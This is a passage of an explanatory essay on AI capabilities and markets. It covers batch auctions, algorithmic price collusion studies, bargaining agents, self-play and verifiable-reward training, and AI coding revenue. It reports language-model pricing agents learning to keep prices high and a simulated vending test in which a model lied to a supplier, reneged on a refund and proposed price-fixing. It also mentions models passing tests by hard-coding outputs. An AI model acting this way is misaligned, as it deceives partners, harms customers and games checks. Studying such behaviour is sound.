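The speed race depends on exchanges giving priority to whoever comes first, a rule they inherited from human trading. In 2015, Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed that this rule rewards speed even when everyone sees the same news at the same instant with the same equipment. Changing the rule would be a good test of whether demand directs research, because it would remove the reward for speed while leaving faster links just as easy to build.

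They propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short period, say a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the trades at a single price. In the earlier example, the dealer would usually have time to cancel the offer. If it were still there, the five firms would have to outbid each other, pushing the price to about £10.02, and the dealer would lose nothing. A lead of five millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last five millionths of a second before the period ended, which would happen one time in 20,000.

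Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They divided what the races cost other traders, 0.0053% of the value traded, by the average dealing cost of just over 0.03%. The figure is a prediction based on trading under the existing rules, and it assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors. The theory also predicts that firms would stop paying for tiny gains in speed.

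Speed bumps are a milder reform. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, at least 35 times the typical winning margin in London. A speed bump helps only if something is exempt from the delay, such as the dealer's cancellation or the exchange's own adjustment of old prices, because messages that are all delayed equally still arrive in the same order. Trading firms object that such exemptions favour one side. Four other exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange, proposed speed bumps between 2016 and 2019, but regulators have not agreed on whether they are a good idea. Firms that profit from the races have a reason to oppose reform, and so do exchanges, which earn money by selling fast data and space for computers beside their own.

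Slower trading might also increase the demand for AI. Hudson River Trading's models have to process events almost instantly, which limits how large they can be. With a tenth of a second for computation, a firm could use a much bigger model, and whoever best predicted the price and the other bids would have an advantage in the auction. Batch auctions could therefore reduce wasteful spending on speed but move some of the money into opponent modelling.

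## What do AI agents learn when they set prices and bargain?

A shop that can predict a competitor's next price may use the prediction to undercut the competitor. It may also predict that undercutting would start a price war, and keep its own price high. Pricing programs in simulated markets often learn to keep prices high, which helps the competitor and hurts the customers. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, meaning that algorithms keep prices above the competitive level although nobody told them to collude. The simulated traders that learned to limit their orders behaved similarly.

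### A price war in numbers

Many of the experiments use a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each seller's product costs $1 to make, the products are similar but not identical, and each customer buys one or goes without. If seller i charges pᵢ, its share of the customers is

e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + the sum of e^((2 − p)/0.25) over all sellers],

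where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. With two sellers and 1,000 customers per period, this gives:

| Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both $1.47 | 472 each | $222 each |
| Both $1.92 | 367 each | $337 each |
| $1.66 and $1.92 | 621 and 220 | $410 and $202 |

The competitive price is $1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. Two independent sellers would also prefer to charge $1.92, but either could then earn an extra $73 by cutting its own price to $1.66.

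Competing repeatedly can remove a seller's incentive to cut its price. Suppose the other seller responds to any cut by charging $1.47 from then on. The seller that cut its price gains $73 once and loses $115 in every later period. If a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, the cut is not profitable as long as δ is at least 73/(73 + 115), or about 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether programs would discover such threats by trial and error. They used Q-learning, the score-keeping method behind the simulated traders. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, so it kept 3,375 scores, one for each price in each of 225 situations. After each sale it updated one of them:

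new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation).

They set δ to 0.95 and, in their main example, α to 0.15. The last term lets a program learn that a price that is profitable now can reduce later profits. Suppose both sellers charge $1.92. If the other seller never reacted, charging $1.66 every period would be worth 410/(1 − 0.95), or 8,200, while staying at $1.92 would be worth 6,740. If the other seller responds by charging $1.47 for one period and both then return to $1.92, the cut is worth 410 + 0.95 × 222 + 0.95² × 6,740, or about 6,704, slightly less than staying at $1.92.

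The punishment can also be in the punisher's interest. A seller that expects the other to charge $1.47 earns $222 by matching that price but only $118 by staying at $1.92.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs until their behaviour stopped changing. On average the programs earned 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, which in the example is about $320 each. The researchers then forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period. Where both had settled on $1.78, the other program typically lowered its price to about $1.54. In most cases prices were back to normal within five to seven periods, and the first program had lost 3–4% of its long-run profit. After a small forced cut, the first program immediately lowered its price again, as though it had learned that punishment would follow.

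High prices might mean that the programs had learned badly, as some of the simulated traders did. Calvano and colleagues tested this by removing the programs' memory or making them ignore future profits. Either change makes threats useless. Prices fell close to the competitive level, which suggests that threats had kept them high. Other economists have shown that programs that experiment too little can also reach prices that look collusive, and the explanation is still disputed.

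The learning method matters too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other methods against each other in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices ended up competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that left out one unusually optimistic method.

Learning by trial and error is also slow. Calvano's programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. The programs began raising prices much earlier, and Calvano and colleagues had deliberately chosen a slow learning method. Still, a company would be unlikely to let a program test prices on its customers for so long.

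People can also collude without agreeing to, so the programs need to be compared with human sellers. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) put both in the same market. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as programs replaced people. With three sellers, programs weakened competition only when most sellers used a program and the human sellers were inexperienced.

### Petrol stations and online shops

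The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. Adopters may differ from other stations, so they used decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

Adopting the software raised margins (price minus fuel cost) by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did, which is a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre. Harrington (2024) notes that a later version of the study found that margins in three-station markets rose only if all three adopted it.

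Better forecasting of demand does not easily explain the pattern, because it should also have helped stations without competitors. The pattern fits the pricing game, in which one seller cannot keep prices high alone. But it does not show that the programs learned to punish price cuts. Two stations with the same supplier might instead raise prices because of how the supplier designed its software, and Harrington identifies a2i Systems as a developer whose software many German stations used.

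Online shops also often automate their prices. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 bestselling products on Amazon that found over a third of the sellers already did so in 2015. Some sellers change their prices much faster than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, every seller's price rises.

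In the two-seller market, speed alone can do this. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week and the other can respond within minutes. The slow seller knows that a price cut would win it little, because the fast one would respond before most customers had bought. Its best price is $1.64, and the fast seller's best response is about $1.55. The slow seller earns about $240 and the fast one $295, compared with $222 each if they set prices at the same time. Neither has threatened or punished the other. Faster pricing here makes the slower competitor richer, unlike a faster cable between stock exchanges.

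### Language models need no practice

A language model can set prices from the first day because it already has general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano's two-seller market for 300 periods. Each copy saw up to 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or price wars. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

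The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level. With the instructions about profitability, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, models with those instructions also said that a lower price sells more, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference.

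Fish and colleagues tested whether the sellers' notes affected prices. They went back to early points in all 42 runs, replaced one seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulation from there. The new prices were substantially higher, while inserting notes about undercutting lowered prices. Worry about price wars was therefore part of the cause of the high prices, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans used the term "price war".

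In early 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and again found high prices. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions about undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level. The wording of the instructions mattered in both studies, but in Garra's it determined whether there was any collusion.

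A merchant may not know that any of this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

### Unequal sellers

Real sellers differ in patience, data and the models they use. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several of these differences in the same market, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They told patient sellers to value next period's profit at 95% of today's and short-sighted sellers to ignore the future. They repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices. The competitive and monopoly prices are again $1.47 and $1.92.

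| The two sellers | DeepSeek-based model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see the other's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | $1.05 |

Theory predicts both effects. The threat of retaliation deters a seller from cutting its price only if that seller cares about future profits and the other seller might notice the cut. If the other seller notices with probability ρ, the patience needed to sustain the $1.92 price in the example rises from 73/(73 + 115) to 73/(73 + 115ρ). The required patience is 0.39 if the other seller notices every cut, but 0.86 if it notices only one in ten.

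The results for the DeepSeek-based model support the paper's title, but those for GPT-5-mini support it less, because unequal pairs of sellers still charged more than a monopolist would. The GPT-5-mini results come from only five runs per condition, but they suggest that differences between sellers may protect customers less as models change.

In a typical run with unequal data, the seller that could see the other's prices responded to a steady $1.60 by settling on $1.55. At those prices, it earns about $277 per 1,000 customers and the other earns $248, so its extra information brings it about 12% more profit than its competitor. It exploits the competitor's ignorance, although both sellers still earn more than they would under full competition.

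Differences in model size had almost no effect on the final price. When a 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, they took longer to settle but still reached $1.78. The larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. But a language model facing a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price. The program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually stopped trying to steady them.

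### More sellers

Economists expect collusion to become harder as sellers multiply, because each has more to gain from cutting its price. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. All four percentages are measured against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the percentages understate collusion in markets with three or more sellers. The table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers and adds Calvano's results for Q-learning. "Profit gain" is the share of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured. For the language models, it is calculated from their average prices.

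| Sellers | Language models' price | Competitive price | Difference | Profit gain, language models | Profit gain, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 91% | 85% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 100% | 64% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 57% | 56% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | 36% | Not reported |

Three language models charged exactly the monopoly price. Collusion among four was weaker and took almost three times as long to appear as with two. With five, prices never settled within 1,000 periods, and the figure reported for them is the lowest price offered at the end, which is only a rough guide. Collusion fades as sellers are added, but more slowly than the published percentages imply.

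### Different models in one market

Lee tested the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning off or at a minimum, in markets with four sellers. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. In these markets, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

| The four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
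| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The model's developer made more difference than any other factor. Claude and Gemini sellers usually settled on a price within about 30 periods and then rarely changed it. GPT sellers gradually raised their prices until they had priced out many of their customers, so they earned less than they would have by competing. They ran on GPT-5 nano, a smaller model than the GPT-5-mini that colluded so readily in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, so models from the same developer can also behave very differently.

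Mixed markets were on average about as collusive as uniform ones, so mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Gemini always opened at $3.00, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a high price. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly more competitive than the average uniform market, and that result depends on the statistical test used. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as identical pairs. The sellers in that study chose quantities of several goods instead of prices, and colluded by dividing the goods between them.

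How a company sets up a model to choose prices can matter as much as which model it uses. In a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they set a new price every period and could see the full price history. When the models instead chose a mix of prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of their own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level.

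That second arrangement was still profitable against older learning programs. Those programs experiment at high prices for a long time, often hundreds of thousands of periods, and the language model undercut them while they learned. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that also used the rival's price to calculate what their other possible prices would have earned. The language model was therefore exploiting its rivals' slow learning, much as the fastest trading firms exploit slower traders.

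### Bargaining agents

Bargaining looks more like a zero-sum contest than pricing does. Suppose a part costs a supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to a manufacturer. If they are sure to trade, each extra dollar on the price moves a dollar from the manufacturer to the supplier. But the trade creates $40 of value, which they lose if talks fail. An agent that gets $24 per deal but drives away one partner in five averages $19.20 per negotiation, less than the $20 it would earn by always splitting the gain evenly.

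Companies already use such agents. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when the AIs turn on each other?* reports that Pactum's software negotiates purchases from smaller suppliers for Walmart. A supplier without its own agent may do worse, but the article gives no figures.

In experiments, the stronger model usually gets the better deal. Zhu and colleagues had language models buy and sell consumer products for imaginary users in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). Users with stronger models did significantly better, but some agents overspent their budgets or agreed to unreasonable deals. Tactics also affected results in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games published in 2024, where a model that pretended to be desperate raised its payoff against GPT-4 by about 20%.

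In a 2025 competition, people wrote instructions for AI agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share, but warm agents did better on every main measure, including how often they reached a deal. An agent trained on total earnings would therefore learn some skills that help both sides.

### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run simulated vending machines for a year. In early 2026 it reported a test in which it told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Running a business alone, the model finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. It negotiated hard with suppliers and falsely told one that it had no other suppliers. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay.

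In a version where several machines competed and their operators could email each other, the same model proposed that they all charge the same prices, and the others agreed. But when a competitor ran short of stock, the model took advantage and sold it goods at a large markup.

Opus 4.6 was also better at ordering and stocking, so its $2,500 advantage can't be attributed to dishonesty alone. The instruction to do whatever it took also invited bad behaviour, and the model showed signs of detecting that it was in a simulation. The test shows that a general-purpose model can fix prices and mislead suppliers without special training, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in a real business with ordinary instructions.

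### When beating the competitor does not pay

Collusion complicates the worry about zero-sum markets, which assumes that firms pay for AI to defeat each other. When the two sellers in the first example raise their prices from $1.47 to $1.92, they gain $232 between them and their customers lose $387. The sellers' ability to predict each other is still adversarial, but it works against their customers. A pricing tool that leads to collusion is worth up to $116 per period to each seller, whereas the tool in Tullock's contest was worth nothing to its two buyers together.

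In the German two-station markets, the first station to adopt the pricing software gained no extra margin until its competitor adopted it too. It may have bought the software to save staff time or respond faster to wholesale prices. The reward for collusion came only with wide adoption, so it is a weak explanation for early spending on AI. A shop that changes prices faster than its competitor can gain straight away, but its competitor gains too.

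Demand for collusion does not seem to have given language models the ability to collude, either. Fish and colleagues used a general-purpose OpenAI model that was not built for pricing, and it avoided price wars from the start. They do not know which part of its training was responsible, but they cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others undercut competitors more and earned less. Competent sellers may simply learn restraint from business writing and experience.

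Firms are buying pricing software. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. They also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun using generative AI in pricing. The faster growth in markups could reflect collusion, better matching of prices to demand, or existing differences between firms that adopt new technology early and those that don't.

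### Can the law reach an agreement nobody made?

Competition law mainly punishes agreements, and there is no agreement when two programs independently learn to keep prices high. Legal action has so far concentrated on competitors that feed private information into the same software, which is easier to prove.

The leading American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and avoid competing. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to use competitors' private data to set current rents, and to train its models on such data only when it is at least a year old. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell with both models tested when one seller could not see the other's past prices, which gives this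 approach some support, but online shops can see each other's prices without sharing data.

In late 2025, New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to every industry and forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into following the algorithm's recommendations. Neither law clearly covers two shops whose separate language models arrive at the same high price.

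Researchers have estimated how much rent software raises rents, but not the effect of the new laws. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through the software adds about $25 a month per apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 in December 2024. Both figures depend on assumptions about what landlords would have charged without the software.

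American prosecutors have signalled that companies cannot blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The simplest precaution is to tell the model not to collude, but experiments disagree about whether that works:

- Garra found that a warning lowered prices without bringing them down to the competitive level.
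- Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable improvement from a written ban.
- Keppo and colleagues found that one instruction cut two patient GPT-5-mini sellers' prices from $2.31 to $1.04.

A price of $1.04 leaves each seller with about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few companies would choose that instruction voluntarily.

Penalties worked more consistently. When Garra deducted expected damages that grew with the overcharge, prices fell close to the competitive level, whatever instructions the sellers had. Adding a new competitor lowered prices further. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built an automatic system that monitored the market and penalised signs of collusion, and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. In both studies, the enforcer knew what a competitive market would look like. A real regulator would have to estimate this, and could punish sellers who raised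 prices only because their costs had risen.

A regulator would also have to decide whether to fine the sellers that raised the price or the ones that profited most. When Lee mixed Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's high opening price raised the market price, but the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned more.

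## Which capabilities matured first, and why?

Adversarial capabilities as a group have not matured before others. Click prediction, a narrow form of opponent modelling, did mature early. Programs that win zero-sum games such as chess and poker also came early, but no market paid for them. Chat models became more persuasive than expert persuaders at about the time they became expert programmers, and it is still unclear whether they can out-negotiate professionals.

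| Capability | Who paid | Could a computer check success? | Data at the start | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | Advertisers | Yes | A record of every ad shown | In use since the early 2000s (no human does this job) |
| Board games and poker | Research budgets | Yes, exactly | The rules were enough | Chess 1997, Go 2016, poker 2017 |
| Diplomacy | Meta's research laboratory | Who won, but not how people would react | About 40,000 games with messages | 2022 |
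| Persuasion | Developers of general chat models | No, people have to respond | Vast amounts of text, few measured conversations | 2025–26, in text |
| Negotiation | The same developers, and a few sellers of bargaining software | The price, but not the partner's goodwill | Few complete records | Unclear |
| Coding | Investors, then businesses | Mostly, by running tests | Vast amounts of public code | Contests 2025, day-long jobs 2026 |
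| Mathematics | AI companies' research budgets | Yes, for numerical answers and formal proofs | Textbooks, papers and contest problems | Contests 2025, famous open problems 2026 |
| Hacking | Mostly the people who paid for coding | Mostly, by running the attack | Public code and reports of past flaws | 2026 |

### Gaps in the record

The table has no row for trading because trading firms publish so little, so its dates probably make adversarial capabilities seem to have matured later than they did. Renaissance Technologies' long run of profits suggests that its programs were out-predicting most human traders by the 1990s, about when computers mastered chess. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that success came from modelling other traders.

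Persuasion is also much harder to score than code. Suppose one chatbot moves opinions one point further than another on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. An experimenter needs about 12,500 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That costs about $42,000 at the price per chat assumed in the 2021 LessWrong post. Comparing two coding models on 500 bugs takes only computing time. Researchers therefore test persuasion far less often than coding, and a very persuasive model could have existed for a year before anyone measured its persuasiveness.

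The standard for "expert" also varies by row. Go programs beat the world's best players, while chat models have beaten champion debaters only in typed conversations, where the models' speed is a large advantage.

### Why zero-sum games came early

Self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, is nearly as old as AI research. Arthur Samuel used it at IBM in the 1950s to improve a draughts program. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used it to train a backgammon program that soon played almost as well as the best humans. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied instead on fast search and hand-tuned rules. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, after training on human games and then through self-play.

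Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from the rules alone. It used a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things: v, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, and p, a probability for each possible move. Training repeated three steps:

1. The program played a game against itself, searching ahead before each move.
2. It recorded the result, z, as 1 or −1, along with π, the share of its search that it had spent on each move.
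3. It adjusted the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, so that v moved towards the actual result and p towards the moves that the search preferred.

If the network gave a position a v of 0.2, meaning a 60% chance of winning, and the player then won, the first term was 0.64. The adjustment then raised v for similar positions. As the network improved, so did its searches, which gave it better moves to imitate. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

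Zero-sum games suit this method unusually well. Each game gives an exact result with no extra work. A developer needs about 4,900 games to tell whether a new version wins 52% of its games against the old one or only 50%, and AlphaGo Zero played that many in under five minutes. One player's forecast is the other's with the sign reversed, so the network learns about both sides from every game. The opponent also improves along with the program, so the games never become too easy.

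Two-player zero-sum games also suit self-play for a mathematical reason. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. A program that finds this strategy by playing itself needs no data on how people play. The guarantee doesn't hold outside such games. Two copies of a driving program might learn to avoid each other by keeping left, then crash in France, where people drive on the right. Similarly, alliances in Diplomacy depend on what the other players expect, and the agent that Meta trained purely by self-play did badly in the full game. To train Cicero, Meta added about 13 million messages from human games.

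Poker programs used a form of self-play based on regret. If a program plays rock against paper, it loses 1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won 1, so its regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, in proportion to its accumulated regrets. If two copies play each other this way for long enough, each one's average play approaches a third for each option, which is the safe strategy.

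In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used a much larger version of this idea to beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Each night it repaired weaknesses in its own strategy that the professionals had found, but it did not try to exploit weaknesses in theirs. It reached expert level with little exploitation or opponent modelling, even though people think of poker as a game of reading others.

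The money for these programs came from research budgets. IBM and Google paid for the best-known board-game systems. The US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office supported Libratus, though neither had a stake in winning at poker. The work didn't need a rich market either, since training Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, used less than $150 worth of rented computing. Demand came after research had produced systems like Libratus. In 2018 the US Army signed a contract worth up to $10 million with Strategy Robot, which one of Libratus's creators had founded to apply such methods to military problems.

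### Rewards that a computer can check

A computer can also check many answers in programming and mathematics, but this was little use until models could sometimes produce a correct one. SWE-bench measures whether models can fix real bugs in public software, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. In October 2023, the best model, whose skill came mostly from imitating text, fixed about 2% of the bugs.

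OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model that developers had trained heavily with verifiable rewards to reason before answering. DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, say 16. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The training then scores each attempt as

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

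and makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With this method, DeepSeek raised an early version of R1 from about 16% to over 70% on the AIME, a hard American school contest.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, but at 0.01% the chance is about one in 600. This is why AI could not learn to code through trial and error until language models had learned enough from human text to succeed occasionally, even though computers could check code decades ago.

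*How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by the venture capital firm Wing, describes the reward in mathematics and code as clean, inexpensive and repeatable millions of times. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* generalises this into a "law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The law can't be tested precisely because nobody has a unit for how verifiable a task is. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, as programming-practice sites do when they write tests for each exercise. Someone has to pay for that preparation, so how verifiable a task is depends partly on demand.

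A model may also pass a check without doing the job, for instance by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. Even so, progress has been very fast. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that the best public model had about a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person about an hour. By late 2026, leading models could often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more.

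Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, each scoring 35 out of 42. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems, mostly with answers a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, AI had solved nearly all of a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

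Two months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean can check a proof even when nobody knows the answer beforehand, so a developer can use it to reward work on problems humans have never solved.

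### The money behind coding

Businesses now spend heavily on AI that writes software. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and reported first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing on 2 November put revenue for the first nine months at $33.2 billion (Sacra, *Anthropic*). About 79% of this came from usage-based charges. None came from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

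The filings do not separate coding from other revenue, but they contain some clues. In the third quarter, business users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent under $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code business users spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. This comparison favors coding because it sets the heaviest Claude Code users against the average non-user.

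Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion in February 2026. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (DoNews, 2026) cites an estimate of about $15 billion by mid-August from the data tracker TickerTrends. That would be a little under a quarter of Anthropic's total, which Sacra estimated at $65 billion a year in July. The $15 billion excludes other companies' coding tools that run on Claude.

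The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $77.3 billion on AI applications in 2026, including $34 billion on AI for coding. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took $24 billion of the coding total. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, so it has a reason to present the market favourably.

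A year earlier the amounts were much smaller. Menlo Ventures (2025) put all business spending on generative AI at $37 billion. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* attributes $4 billion of that to coding tools and $660 million to marketing tools. The gap between coding and marketing counts against the effort claim, but the figures cover only what businesses buy, so they leave out what Meta spends on its own ad models and most of what trading firms spend on theirs.

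By November 2025, before most of the coding revenue had arrived, the best model could already fix about 81% of the bugs in a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. Customers' payments therefore cannot have funded much of the early progress. Investors funded it, and some of them had other aims. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million for research into reliable and steerable AI.

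Investors can anticipate demand, though, as the drug companies in Acemoglu and Linn's study did. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million software developers and testers in 2024, with median pay of about $131,000. Their wages came to roughly $250 billion a year, more than Meta earns from advertising. An investor in 2021 could guess, before seeing any sales, that a machine that could program would be valuable.

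Checkable work is also easier to sell. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Code as an agent that plans, writes, tests and debugs. A customer can run the same tests to see whether the job is done. DoNews gives this as a reason programmers took up AI agents before other office workers, and SaaStr expects AI to sell slowly wherever its benefits are hard to quantify. The coding market is therefore large partly because code is easy to check, so market size and checkability are not independent causes.

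### Three explanations compared

The next table shows how well each explanation alone accounts for when each ability arrived. The entries are rough judgements, and eight cases are too few for a statistical test.

| Capability | Size of demand | Checkable feedback | Available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | Right | Right | Right |
| Board games and poker | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Diplomacy | Wrong | Partly right | Partly right |
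| Persuasion | Partly right | Wrong | Right |
| Negotiation | Wrong | Partly right | Right |
| Coding | Partly right | Right | Right |
| Mathematics | Wrong | Right | Partly right |
| Hacking | Partly right | Right | Partly right |

**Size of demand** is the weakest explanation. Hardly anyone would pay for a program that plays Go or Diplomacy, and the market for research mathematics is tiny, yet all three came early or on time. Companies buy and sell trillions of dollars' worth of goods under negotiated contracts, yet bargaining is still the least settled row. Advertisers would have paid a great deal for a persuasive chatbot in 2015, but they had to wait for general language models.

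**Checkable feedback** fails as an explanation mainly for persuasion, where chat models reached expert level through general skill, without an automatic reward. But it explains well how much targeted training helps. Rewards for right answers raised DeepSeek's model's score on the AIME by more than 50 percentage points, while the reward model for persuasion added only 0.6 points to commercial models' effect on opinions. The scales and methods differ, but the contrast is in the direction that checkability predicts.

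**Available data** does not explain progress in games, where the best programs needed no human examples. It also does not explain why coding and mathematics improved so suddenly after 2024, since the stock of human-written code and proofs did not suddenly grow. It better explains the difference between persuasion and negotiation, because the internet is full of people arguing, while companies rarely publish a whole negotiation along with what each side would have accepted.

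Some combination of the three is likely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2026 that capability is roughly verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value, according to online notes by dsebastien. The formula is more a rough summary than a measurement, and it fits persuasion poorly, because multiplying by a verifiability near zero should leave almost no capability. The table better fits a looser version, in which human data gives a model its first competence, checkable rewards can then improve it quickly, and expected demand affects which checks developers build. On that view, advertisers could still speed up progress in persuasion by supplying sales records as the missing reward.

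### Hacking: an adversarial ability without adversarial customers

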